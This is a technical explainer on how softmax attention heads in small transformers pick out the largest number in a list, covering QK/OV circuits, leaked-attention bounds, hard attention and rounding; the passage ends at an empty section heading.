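# Soft argmax: how softmax attention heads find the largest item in a list

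## How an attention head selects and copies a token

A transformer, the kind of neural network used in nearly all large language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, here, whole numbers) and outputs a prediction at each place in the sequence. Its attention heads are the parts that carry information from one token to another, which they do by averaging. A head gives each token within its reach a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of what the tokens hold. If one weight is close to 1, the output is close to a copy of what that token holds, so a head can pick the largest number out of a list by giving it nearly all the weight.

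Softmax produces the weights. A more accurate name for it is softargmax, because it is a softened version of argmax, which finds the position of the largest item.

### From a list to an answer

A very small transformer is enough to show the mechanism. It needs only one layer and one head, without the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the other standard component, which processes each position separately. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained such models on Max-of-K, the task of outputting the largest of K integer tokens, each from 0 to 63. The list [3, 9, 5] passes through such a model as follows.

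Nothing in the architecture marks the token 9 as larger than the token 5, so the model has to learn the order of the numbers from examples. An embedding table E holds one vector for each vocabulary entry, and a second table P holds one for each position. Training adjusts both tables. The model adds the two vectors, so a 9 in second place becomes E(9) + P(2). The three sums are the starting contents of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. In this description, the components read from it and write to it through linear maps.

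The head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices, Q, K and V, and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what a position is searching for, the key what a token offers to such a search, and the value what the token passes on if it receives weight. The score of token j for position i is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head width d, which was 32 in the Max-of-K models:

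sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Many papers call this score an attention logit. A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever token j comes after position i, which gives that token a weight of exactly 0. In [3, 9, 5], the first position can attend only to the 3, the second to the 3 and the 9, and the last to the whole list. The answer therefore has to come from the last position, and the model computes that position's query from the 5.

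Softmax turns that position's scores into weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

Suppose each token's score is half its number, so 3, 9 and 5 score 1.5, 4.5 and 2.5. Softmax converts these scores to weights of 0.042, 0.844 and 0.114. The head uses these weights to average the three value vectors, multiplies the result by an output matrix O and adds it to the residual stream at the last position.

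Finally, the unembedding, a matrix U, converts the vector at the last position into one number for each vocabulary entry, called its output logit. The entry with the highest logit is the model's answer. Suppose full attention to a token would add 10 to that token's own output logit and nothing to any other. The head then adds 8.4 to the output logit of 9, 1.1 to that of 5 and 0.4 to that of 3, and the model answers 9. A weighted average of the numbers in the list would be 8.3, which is not one of them. The model can still answer correctly because the head averages contributions to the output logits, and the highest logit is chosen only afterwards.

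Practical models have many heads in each layer, but Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Transformer Cookbook* that single-head attention can emulate multi-head attention.

### The QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path

Elhage and colleagues rearranged these steps so that chains of matrices collapse into tables that a person can read. Writing x for an embedding as a row vector and substituting the definitions of query and key gives

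score = x(query token) · Q · Kᵀ · x(key token)ᵀ / √d

Multiplying this out for every pair of tokens gives the QK circuit, a table with the score of every key token for every query token. In the Max-of-K models it has 64 rows and 64 columns. The row for query token 5 would hold the scores of the example: 1.5 in column 3, 4.5 in column 9, 2.5 in column 5. The same treatment of V, O and U gives the OV circuit, another 64 by 64 table, whose entry in row 9 and column 5 is the change in the output logit of 5 when the head attends fully to a 9. One route remains, the direct path, which runs from the embedding of the last token along the residual stream to the unembedding and bypasses the head. Together they make up the whole model:

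output logits = a₁ · OV(3) + a₂ · OV(9) + a₃ · OV(5) + direct(5)

Here OV(9) is the OV circuit's row for token 9. Position vectors complicate the tables a little because they enter every product alongside the embeddings. Gross and colleagues added the average position vector to the token embeddings and kept each position's deviation from that average as a separate term.

The QK circuit determines how much weight each token gets, and the OV circuit determines what a token with that weight adds to the output. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run twice, first to record the attention weights and then with those weights held fixed. In a model without MLPs or normalisation layers, the output logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so softmax is the only nonlinear step before the final choice of an answer.

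The separation also limits what one head can do, since the effect of attending to a token cannot depend on which token made the query. Elhage and colleagues found the resulting errors in language models. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Taking a maximum avoids this problem because if 9 is the largest number, the right answer is 9 whichever token comes last.

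The task needs an OV circuit that copies, meaning that attention to a token raises that token's own output logit above the others. In the table, copying appears as large entries along the diagonal. Copying is also common in language models. In one small one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of 12 heads copied to a significant degree. They based this on the degree to which the OV circuit's eigenvalues are positive, and warned that this summary statistic is strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. With 64 tokens, one can read the diagonal directly instead of relying on the statistic.

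The direct path carries much less information. A transformer with no layers consists only of this path, so it can predict only from the current token. For [3, 9, 5], the path transmits the final 5 but not the 9, so at most it can help rule out answers below 5.

### Argmax, softmax and the smooth maximum

People often confuse argmax, softmax and log-sum-exp, which all take a list of scores but return different things. Argmax returns the position of the largest score. For the scores 1.5, 4.5 and 2.5, that is the second position, which the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) writes as the vector (0, 1, 0). Softmax returns a weight for each position, here (0.042, 0.844, 0.114). Log-sum-exp, also known as the smooth maximum, returns a single value, the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials. Here it is 4.67, slightly above the maximum of 4.5.

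The textbook treats "softmax" as a misnomer for softargmax. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, agree in a footnote but keep the familiar word, mainly to match current software. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, warn that some authors use "softmax" to mean log-sum-exp. In work on attention, the word means the weighting. The two functions are closely related mathematically, since the weight that softmax gives a token equals the rate at which log-sum-exp rises as that token's score rises.

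Argmax would suit the task better than softmax if attention heads did not have to be trained by gradient descent. Its output stays constant under small changes to the scores and jumps when one score overtakes another, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Softmax can be trained this way because its gradient is nonzero everywhere.

How nearly softmax matches argmax depends on the scale of the scores. The inverse temperature, λ, is a factor that multiplies every score before softmax. (Temperature, the reciprocal, is a term from statistical physics.) For the three scores above, with log-sum-exp defined as the logarithm of the sum of exp(λsⱼ), divided by λ, the results are these:

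| Inverse temperature λ | Weight on 3 | Weight on 9 | Weight on 5 | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.227 | 0.481 | 0.292 | 7.43 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 4.5001 |

The weights approach one third each as λ falls towards 0, and the weight on the 9 approaches 1 as λ grows without limit. Log-sum-exp also approaches the maximum from above as λ grows. Gao and Pavel give the standard bound that, for n scores, log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by at most log(n)/λ. They also note that softmax comes near argmax only if the leading scores are not too close together. For example, at λ = 4, two scores of 4.5 and 4.4 split the weight about 60 to 40.

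Gao and Pavel give another description of softmax that explains why it spreads weight. Softmax is the weighting that maximises the weighted average of the scores plus 1/λ times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. Without the entropy term, the best weighting would put everything on the top score. The entropy term increases as the weight spreads out, but its effect shrinks as λ grows. At λ = 1, the example has an average score of 4.15 and an entropy of 0.52, which add up to 4.67, the value of log-sum-exp.

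Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights, because the extra factor cancels in the division. The weights depend only on differences between scores, so it is useful to work with each token's score gap, which is the highest score minus that token's score. In the example, the gap is 2 for the token 5 and 3 for the token 3. Raw entries in different rows of a QK circuit aren't comparable for the same reason, since each row belongs to a different query and adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the attention.

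A trained head usually has no separate parameter for λ. But doubling the query matrix doubles every score, so training can sharpen a head's attention by scaling up its weight matrices.

### Hard attention and ties

Theoretical work often replaces softmax with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to assign the weight when several tokens tie for the highest score. On the list [9, 3, 9], where the two 9s tie, leftmost hard attention gives the weights (1, 0, 0), rightmost gives (0, 0, 1), and average-hard attention gives (½, 0, ½). Softmax approaches average-hard attention as λ grows, because it gives equal scores equal weights at every temperature. It can imitate leftmost or rightmost attention only if the scores include a small position-dependent term that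 breaks the tie.

The choice between tied tokens doesn't affect Max-of-K, because either 9 yields the answer 9, but it matters a good deal elsewhere. In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) studied transformers with fixed numerical precision, no position embeddings and a mask that hides the current token and later ones. They proved that these models recognise strictly fewer formal languages with leftmost attention alone than with rightmost attention. For example, if all earlier tokens tie, rightmost attention fetches the immediately preceding token, whereas leftmost attention always fetches the first. Jerad and colleagues combine their proof with an earlier result by Li and Cotterell to conclude that leftmost attention, average-hard attention and softmax are equally expressive under these conditions. Rightmost attention is more expressive than all three, so it is a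 poor stand-in for softmax in these models.

### Why the maximum makes a good test

Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its output depends on only a constant number of its inputs, however many there are. The maximum is sharp because it always equals one of its inputs, whereas the average of n items depends on all of them, each with a share of 1/n. Softmax attention is like an average because an exponential is never zero, so every unmasked token keeps some weight. Finding the maximum is therefore a task that a softmax head can't compute exactly, but a program can easily check the model's answer.

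Even a small change to the example shows the mismatch. If the 3 in [3, 9, 5] becomes a 4, which has a score of 2, the maximum is still 9, but the weight on the 9 drops from 0.844 to 0.821. Leaked attention, the total weight on tokens that do not have the highest score, rises from 0.156 to 0.179. Neither leak is close to large enough to change the model's answer here, because the model outputs the token with the highest logit, which is still 9.

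## How much attention leaks to tokens that are not the maximum

The leaks of 0.156 and 0.179 in the last example follow entirely from the score gaps. Let a token's scaled gap g be its score gap times the inverse temperature λ. Softmax gives that token e^(−g) times the weight of the top token. In [3, 9, 5], with λ = 1, the 5 has a gap of 2 and gets 0.135 times the weight of the 9, while the 3 has a gap of 3 and gets 0.050 times that weight. Write R for the sum of these ratios over all the rivals, the tokens below the maximum. Since the weights add up to 1, a single top token has the weight 1/(1 + R), which leaves

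leaked attention = R / (1 + R)

Here R is 0.185, so the fraction of attention that leaks is 0.185/1.185, or 0.156. The same fraction can be calculated from the amount by which log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum. At λ = 1 that excess is ln(1 + R), which is 0.17 in the example, and 1 − e^(−0.17) is also 0.156.

Work on making language models faster has also produced results about leaked attention. Top-k attention keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens and rescales their weights to add up to 1. In *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting change in the weights by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. They proved that this distance equals the original weight on the discarded tokens. When k = 1 and there are no ties, top-k attention is hard attention, so the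 distance equals the leak. Some other papers use the full sum, which is twice the leak, so their bounds look weaker by a factor of 2.

### Rivals that all have the same gap

Suppose all n − 1 rivals have the same scaled gap g. Then R is (n − 1)e^(−g), and the leak becomes

leaked attention = (n − 1) / (n − 1 + e^g)

At g = 5, the top token gets e^g, or about 148, times as much attention as each other token. The other tokens together get only 2% of the attention in a list of 4 tokens, but 87% in a list of 1,000.

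Solving for g gives the gap that holds the leak to a chosen level ε:

g = ln(n − 1) + ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The required gap g is the sum of a term that depends only on the list's length n and a term that depends only on how much leakage is tolerated. Doubling a long list raises the required gap by about 0.69, and cutting a small tolerated leak to a tenth raises it by about 2.3. When g = ln(n − 1), exactly half the attention leaks.

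| List length n | Leak at g = 5 | Leak at g = 10 | Gap needed for a 1% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.01% | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 87.1% | 4.3% | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 97.8% | 18.4 |

Equal gaps are also the worst case when only the smallest gap, g, is known. Each token below the top has a gap of at least g, so it adds at most e^(−g) to R. The equal-gap formula is therefore an upper bound for any list with a single top token.

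Many proofs replace the denominator 1 + R by 1 to get the simpler bound (n − 1)e^(−g). For 1,000 tokens at g = 11.5, this bound is 1.01%, while the true worst case is 1.00%. At g = 5 it is 673%, which is useless because the leak cannot exceed 100%. *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression* (2026) adds an allowance for noisy scores. If each score can be wrong by up to r, the top token may lose r while a rival gains r, so an intended gap of δ guarantees an actual gap of only δ − 2r.

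The same calculation gives the inverse temperature λ needed to keep the leak within a chosen limit ε. According to a lemma in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025), no weight differs from its hard-attention value by more than ε if λ is at least (ln(n − 1) − ln ε) divided by the gap between the two highest scores before multiplying by λ. In the running example, where each token's score is half its number, the 9 and an 8 are 0.5 apart. For a list of 1,000 tokens, λ of about 23 would then guarantee a leak of at most 1%.

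Logarithmic growth is slow, but a trained head's scores span a limited range. Veličković and colleagues proved that if this range stays fixed as the list grows, every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also measured the difference between each head's highest and lowest scores in Google's language models Gemma 2B and 7B, using a file of about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger, with maxima of 14.8 and 32.7. No gap can exceed this difference, so a head with a range of 5.7 that attends over all 4,000 tokens can't give any one of them more than about 7% of its weight. A range of 14.8 would permit a leak as low as 0.15%. Many heads may not need to single out one token, so the averages don't indicate a defect, but they do suggest that picking one token out of thousands takes a head with an unusually wide range.

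### Scores that fall with rank or distance

In a list of distinct numbers, the rivals usually have different gaps. Suppose the scaled score drops by g at each further rank, so that the gaps are g, 2g, 3g and so on. With r = e^(−g), the ratios form a geometric series:

R = r + r² + … + r^(n−1) < r / (1 − r)

Substituting this upper bound for R in R/(1 + R) gives r, so the leak is below e^(−g) for a list of any length. At g = 5, the leak is 0.67% whether the list has 4 tokens or a million. A gap of 4.6 is enough for a 1% leak.

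A thousand ranks spaced 4.6 apart cover a score range of about 4,600 units, while the equal-gap list needs only 11.5 units for the same leak. The guarantee depends on the score step, the rise in score when a token's value rises by one. In the running example the step is 0.5, so the formula guarantees only that the leak stays below 61%. The guarantee applies only to lists without repeats, and a Max-of-K list of more than 64 tokens must contain repeats.

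A head that selects by position can have rivals on both sides of its target. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues consider scores that are at least γ below the peak one position away, at least 2γ below it two positions away, and so on in both directions. There are up to two rivals at each distance, which doubles the upper bound on R and gives a leak of at most 2r/(1 + r), with r = e^(−γ). At γ = 5 this is 1.3%. Their Lemma 6 bounds the error in the head's output by 4e^(−γ) times the largest absolute value that any token passes on. The 4 combines a factor of 2 for the two sides of the peak with another factor of 2 because the target and its rivals can have values of opposite sign.

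This bound depends on length if the head has to return a position number, because the largest value is then n. For that case, Yang and colleagues use scores that fall as a parabola, with gaps from the maximum of γ, 4γ, 9γ and so on. Attention weight then shrinks with distance much faster than the position numbers grow, so the error stays below 1.5e^(−γ) for any γ of at least 1.

Most lists lie between equal gaps and steadily falling scores. Tzachristas and colleagues give a bound for a list with a few close rivals and many distant ones, which adds the two groups' contributions. In a list of 1,000 tokens with three rivals at a gap of 6 and 996 at a gap of 12, the close rivals contribute 0.0074 to R and the distant ones 0.0061, so the leak is about 1.3%. The equal-gap formula, which uses only the closest rival's gap, gives a bound of 71%.

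They also analysed scores drawn independently from a normal distribution. Attention is then spread over many tokens even when the scores vary widely. With a standard deviation of 3, their formula implies that the top quarter of the tokens in a long list share 99% of the weight. Real scores needn't be normally distributed, and those they measured in BERT, an older language model, had heavier tails.

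### From leaked attention to output error

Leaked attention matters only so far as it changes what the head passes on. Let L be the leak, v* the value vector of the top token, and u the average of the rivals' value vectors, weighted by their shares of the leak. The head's output is (1 − L)v* + Lu, so

output − v* = L(u − v*)

Tzachristas and colleagues proved the corresponding identity for every k. An average of vectors can't be farther from v* than the farthest of them, so **the output error is at most the leak L times the largest distance between the top token's value vector and a rival's.** If no value vector is longer than C, the error is at most 2CL.

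The bound also applies to a single output logit, with entries of the OV circuit in place of value vectors. For the output logit of 9 in the running example, the entries for the 9 and for either smaller number differ by 10, so the bound on the error is 0.156 × 10 = 1.56, which equals the actual error. For the output logit of 5, the bound is also 1.56, but the actual error is 1.14 because only part of the leaked attention goes to the 5.

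Even a large leak can leave the answer unchanged. In the list of 1,000 tokens at g = 5, the top token has 13% of the weight and each other token has less than 0.09%. If all the tokens were distinct and each raised only its own output logit, by the same amount per unit of weight, the maximum would still have by far the highest logit. The leak would matter more if a later layer relied on a close copy of v*, since 87% of the weight is on other tokens.

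### Repeated numbers and near-ties

Copies of the runner-up are more likely to cause a wrong answer than the same number of different rivals, because they all raise the same output logit. If there are m copies and a single maximum at gap g, the copies together get more weight than the maximum when m is larger than e^g. In the running example, the gap between 9 and 5 is 2, and e² is about 7.4, so one 9 gets 51% of the weight against seven 5s but only 48% against eight. The gap between 9 and 8 is only 0.5, so two 8s are enough to outweigh a 9. In the list [9, 8, 8], the 9 gets 45% of the weight and the 8s get 55%, and the model answers 8.

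With perfect copying, a leak below one half can't cause an error, because the other tokens together then get less weight than the maximum. A gap above ln(n − 1) guarantees this for every list of n tokens. Some lists are safe with a smaller gap, but a list of one maximum and n − 1 copies of the runner-up is not.

Copies of the maximum have the opposite effect. With k of them and n − k rivals at gap g, the leak is

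leaked attention = (n − k) / (n − k + k·e^g)

This is the equal-gap case of the bound that Tzachristas and colleagues proved for top-k attention. For 1,000 tokens at g = 5, ten copies of the maximum reduce the leak from 87% to 40%, and a hundred reduce it to 6%. The copies share the remaining weight equally, which does no harm if their value vectors are the same. (If the value vectors also carry information about position, the head returns an average over the copies' positions.)

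The formula depends on n and k only through the ratio (n − k)/k, so the leak doesn't grow with length if the maximum makes up a fixed share of the list. Long lists drawn at random from 64 numbers meet this condition on average, because about one token in 64 is a 63. Accuracy can therefore look much better on these lists than on lists where the maximum occurs once.

In a near-tie, two tokens stand well above the rest but close to each other. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* treats this case separately. If the two highest scores differ by δ and λ is large enough to suppress all other tokens, the weights approach

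1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)) and e^(−λδ) / (1 + e^(−λδ))

When λδ = 0.1, attention splits 52.5% to 47.5% between the two tokens. If the tokens are whole numbers and scores rise steadily with value, two different tokens are at least one score step apart, which limits how close a near-tie can be. Real numbers can be arbitrarily close together, so no finite λ separates every pair.

The effect of a near-tie depends on how much the value vectors differ. A head that returns the number itself makes only a small error if it averages 9 and 8.99. If there are two items and each score is a times the item's number, the error is at most 0.28/a, however close the numbers are. In Max-of-K, 8 and 9 are separate answers, so the error has no such bound.

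### How rounding makes soft attention exactly hard

In exact arithmetic every rival keeps some weight, but computers round very small numbers to zero. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit floating-point format is 2^(−149), and any positive number below half of that rounds to 0. Standard softmax code first subtracts the highest score from all the scores, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the top token's exponential is e^0 = 1 and each rival's is e^(−g). Once g exceeds 150 ln 2, about 104, the computer stores every rival's exponential as 0, and the top token gets a weight of exactly 1 however long the list is.

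Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, use this effect to construct transformers that provably simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with numerical precision that doesn't grow with the input. A score gap of 256 makes their softmax identical to hard attention. The gap is measured after dividing by the square root of the head width, so in a head of width 32 the dot products must differ by about 1,449. The proof requires a softmax routine that subtracts the maximum and returns exactly 0 for the exponential of any number at or below −256. The routine must not put a positive floor under the weights, cap the scores or add a small constant to the denominator. The selected value must also be a number that the format can store exactly, such as 0 or 1. Zhou and Lu make no claim about fused attention kernels, which speed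 up attention by combining softmax with the multiplications around it.

Keeping the leak small does not require a gap this large. Even in exact arithmetic, a gap of 104 keeps the leak below 1% for lists of up to about 10^43 tokens. Rounding makes the error exactly zero, so it cannot build up over a long computation. On the code file, the widest range for any Gemma head was 32.7, well below the threshold.

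In principle, multiplying the scores by a large enough constant turns any hard-attention construction into a softmax one. But in several earlier constructions the gaps between scores shrink as a power of the list's length, so the constant has to grow as a power of the length too. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) avoid this in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* by designing transformers with well-separated scores and a residual stream that contains only −1, 0 and 1. They allow the models' depth and width to grow with the logarithm of the context length, and estimate that the models tolerate rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

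Yang and colleagues describe a cheaper method in *The Transformer Cookbook*, for cases in which the head retrieves a 0 or a 1 and the list has at most N tokens. The attention stays soft, and an MLP corrects the output afterwards:

1. Scale up the query matrix until the gap is ln(8N), which is 9.0 for N = 1,000.
2. A standard bound puts the sum of the absolute changes in the weights at no more than 2N·e^(−g). With this gap it equals 2N/8N, or 1/4, so the output is within 1/4 of the correct value.
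3. An MLP then maps everything up to 1/4 to exactly 0 and everything from 3/4 upwards to exactly 1. The function 2·ReLU(x − ¼) − 2·ReLU(x − ¾) does this, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by 0.

The exact leak formula shows that the method uses a larger gap than it needs. At a gap of ln(8N), the leak is below 1/9, and the error is also below 1/9 because the values differ by at most 1. A gap of ln(3(N − 1)), which is 8.0 for N = 1,000, would be enough to keep the error to at most 1/4.

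This correction isn't possible when the values can be arbitrary numbers, so errors from one layer pass into the next. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues proved that softmax can still approximate a whole average-hard transformer to within 1/n, or any fixed power of 1/n. If the initial vectors stay bounded and γ is the smallest gap in any layer, the inverse temperature needed grows no faster than (1/γ)·log(n/γ), but with a constant factor that depends exponentially on the number of layers.

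## How queries and keys rank tokens by value

The formulas for leaked attention take the score gaps as given. The QK circuit produces these gaps, but a head can't produce every possible table of scores. Each score is a sum of d products, one for each component of the query and key vectors, where d is the head's width. The table is therefore a sum of d simpler tables, each with entries of the form a(q)b(k) for query q and key k. The rank of a table is the smallest number of such tables that add up to it, so a head of width d can't produce a table of rank higher than d. Different comparisons between numbers need tables of different rank.

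### Three comparisons built by hand

Suppose the tokens are the numbers 0 to 9 and the list is [3, 9, 6, 1]. A separate token after the list holds a 4 and makes the query, and a mask stops the head from attending to that token itself. The head could look for the largest number in the list, which is 9, for the number closest to 4, which is 3, or for the smallest number above 4, which is 6. These scores for query 4 would do it:

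| Key token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Closest to 4 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 0 | −9 |
| Smallest above 4 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A head that finds the largest number needs the same scores whichever token makes the query. The query can be 1 for every token and the key for token k can be k itself, so a width of one is enough. The full table of scores then has ten identical rows and a rank of one. The query matrix can produce this constant query only if the embeddings of all the tokens share some component. (The vectors here leave out the division by √d, which a query √d times as long would cancel.)

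A rank-one score table has entries of the form a(q)·b(k). Queries with positive a(q) all rank the keys in the same order, queries with negative a(q) reverse that order, and queries with a(q) = 0 give every key the same score. A head with such a table can find the largest or the smallest number, but it can't attend most to numbers near 4 when the query is 4 and to numbers near 7 when the query is 7.

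A natural score for finding the number closest to q is −(q − k)², which expands to −q² + 2qk − k². The term −q² is the same for every key, so it doesn't affect the softmax and can be dropped. The remaining 2qk − k² is the dot product of the query (q, 1) and the key (2k, −k²), and the table has rank two. Yang and colleagues give this construction in *The Transformer Cookbook* as a way to look up an item by its index. With the query (4, 1), the 3 has the key (6, −9) and scores 15, while the 6 has the key (12, −36) and scores 12. An exact match always scores 1 more than a number that is one away from the target. Two numbers equally far from the target, such as 3 and 5, tie and get equal attention.

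To find the smallest number above the query q, a head needs a score that jumps just above q and then falls. One choice is 12 − k for keys k above q and −k for all others. The 12 ensures that even a 9 above the query scores 3 more than a 0 below it. The key for k can be a nine-dimensional vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere (all zeros for token 0), so that the query vector lists the desired scores for tokens 1 to 9. For q = 4, the query vector is (−1, −2, −3, −4, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3). A head with fewer than nine dimensions cannot reproduce these scores, because the full score table has rank nine. Adding a constant to each row, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, does not lower the rank.

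In all three cases the best token leads its closest rival by 3, so about 95% of the attention goes to the right place:

| Attention to | 3 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.002 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |
| Closest to 4 | 0.952 | under 0.0001 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |
| Smallest above 4 | 0.0001 | 0.047 | 0.952 | 0.0009 |

A head can easily have the width of nine needed for ten tokens, but the rank of the cut grows with the vocabulary. For 64 numbers the rank is 63, so a head of width 32 has to approximate the cut. The singular values of a matrix, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions, indicate how close the approximation can be. For a pure cut on ten values, with a 1 wherever k is above q and a 0 elsewhere, the nonzero singular values are 6.05, 2.04, 1.24, 0.91, 0.74, 0.63, 0.57, 0.53 and 0.51. The squares of the two largest make up 91% of the sum of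 all the squares. A narrow head mostly loses the sharp edge along the diagonal, which separates the query's own value from the next one up.

A head of width two could instead attend most to the number closest to q + 1. For query 4 this works on the example list and gives the 6 a weight of 0.95. For query 6 it fails, because the target is 7 and the 6 in the list is closer to it than the correct answer, 9. The approximation therefore works well only when the next larger number is close to the query. A model that sorts a list must find the next larger number at every step, and the sorting head that Qi and Zhong analysed does filter for tokens above the last one written.

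### Range against separation

The other limit is on the spread of the scores, meaning the difference between the highest and lowest score for one query. Ranking v values with a score step of s requires a spread of s(v − 1). A step of 4.6, which keeps the leak below 1% for any list of distinct numbers, requires a spread of 41 for 10 values, 290 for 64 and 455 for 100. The widest spread found in the Gemma models was 32.7, which would allow equal steps of only 0.52 for 64 values. A 9 would then get 1.7 times the weight of an 8. A head could reduce the spread it needs by using smaller steps for numbers that are rarely the maximum.

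Looking for the closest number needs a much larger spread. With the parabola, the spread for a query at either end of a range of v values is (v − 1)² times the gap between an exact match and its neighbour, which is 81 times the gap for 10 values and 3,969 times for 64. The cut has a spread of only 11 in the example, against 9 for the plain ranking, but it needs more width.

Placing the numbers on a circle requires a smaller spread of scores than placing them on a parabola. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) represents number j out of m by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πj/m. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for equal numbers and smaller for all others. The matrix of these scores also has rank two. With m = 10, neighbouring numbers score 0.19 less than an exact match,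 so scaling that gap up to 1 produces a spread of about 10, compared with 81 for the parabola. The circle makes 9 and 0 neighbours, but this does no harm in dictionary lookup, the task Hampe and colleagues studied, because the head needs an exact match. Placing the ten numbers on a half circle separates 9 from 0, so the score falls steadily with distance, but it raises the spread to about 33.

On either curve, more values mean smaller gaps, so the head needs larger weights or more precise arithmetic. Hampe and colleagues proved that the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Their proof uses hard attention and an embedding of four numbers per token. The small transformers they trained learned the task, but with wider embeddings than the proof requires.

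How large can the spread be? Veličković and colleagues proved a bound that depends on the weights. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most by which it can lengthen any vector. If σ_Q and σ_K are these values for the query and key matrices, y is the vector that makes the query and x ranges over the vectors that make the keys, then no score can be larger in size than σ_Q σ_K ‖y‖ max‖x‖. Scores lie between minus this amount and plus this amount, so

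spread ≤ 2 σ_Q σ_K ‖y‖ max‖x‖ / √d

The published version omits the √d because it defines scores without that division.

In the hand-built head for the largest number, the bound is 18 and the actual spread is 9. If the keys run from −4.5 to 4.5 instead of 0 to 9, the attention is the same but the longest key is half as long, so the bound drops to 9 and equals the spread. A head of width 32 that ranks 64 numbers with a step of 1 needs a spread of 63, so the product σ_Q σ_K ‖y‖ max‖x‖ must be at least 178. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since large weights can also produce a wide spread in the wrong order.

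Many transformers apply layer normalisation just before a head. This fixes the lengths of x and y, so only the query and key matrices can then increase the bound. Veličković and colleagues tracked both sides of the inequality while training a single-head model to find a maximum, from ten random starts. Both the spread and the bound grew, even though the training penalised large weights. The researchers suggest two reasons why large models nevertheless keep their spreads moderate. Errors in the training data may discourage very large weights, and the gradient that would push the other scores down may vanish once a head is sharp.

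### Numbers split into digits

So far each number has been one token. Many language models split numbers into several tokens, so no single token holds the value the head has to rank. In [38, 71, 75], with one token per digit, the highest tens digit is 7 and the highest ones digit is 8. Two heads that selected these separately would produce 78, which isn't in the list. The model has to combine the digits of each number before it compares numbers.

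In April 2026, Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, set a puzzle called *Max of List*, which asked participants to work out how two trained models find the largest number in a list. Both models consist only of attention layers and reach 100% accuracy. The easier model has one layer and takes each number from 0 to 9 as a single token. The harder one has two layers and takes each number from 0 to 99 as a tens token and a ones token.

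A simple two-layer algorithm can rank two-digit numbers whose digits are separate tokens. In the first layer, a head at each ones digit u attends to the previous token and copies the tens digit t, so the position of u now holds both digits. In the second layer, the key at that position can be 10t + u, and a constant query ranks the numbers with a rank-one table, as before. A single layer can't do this because its keys depend only on each token and its position.

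The first step has to be accurate, since an error of 0.1 in the copied tens digit can cancel a difference of 1 in the ones digit. Suppose the list contains 70 and 69, and the head that copies the 7 leaks 5% of its attention to a 0. The copied digit is then 6.65, and the 70 counts as 66.5. If the 69 is copied cleanly, it now ranks first, and sharpening the second head's attention would only put more weight on the 69.

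It isn't known whether the trained model uses this algorithm. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, the index page of the series, lists no solutions, and there seems to be no public solution to the two-digit puzzle. An unsigned web page titled *April 2026 Puzzle 1(a)* has partial results for the single-digit model, which has four heads of width 16. The same special answer token follows every list and produces the query, so a constant query is easy to learn. In a sample of 10,000 lists, one head always attended most to the maximum, and copies of the maximum received 99% of its attention. The head's contribution to the output had not yet been tested, so its role in the answer remains a plausible guess.

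### Number comparison in pretrained language models

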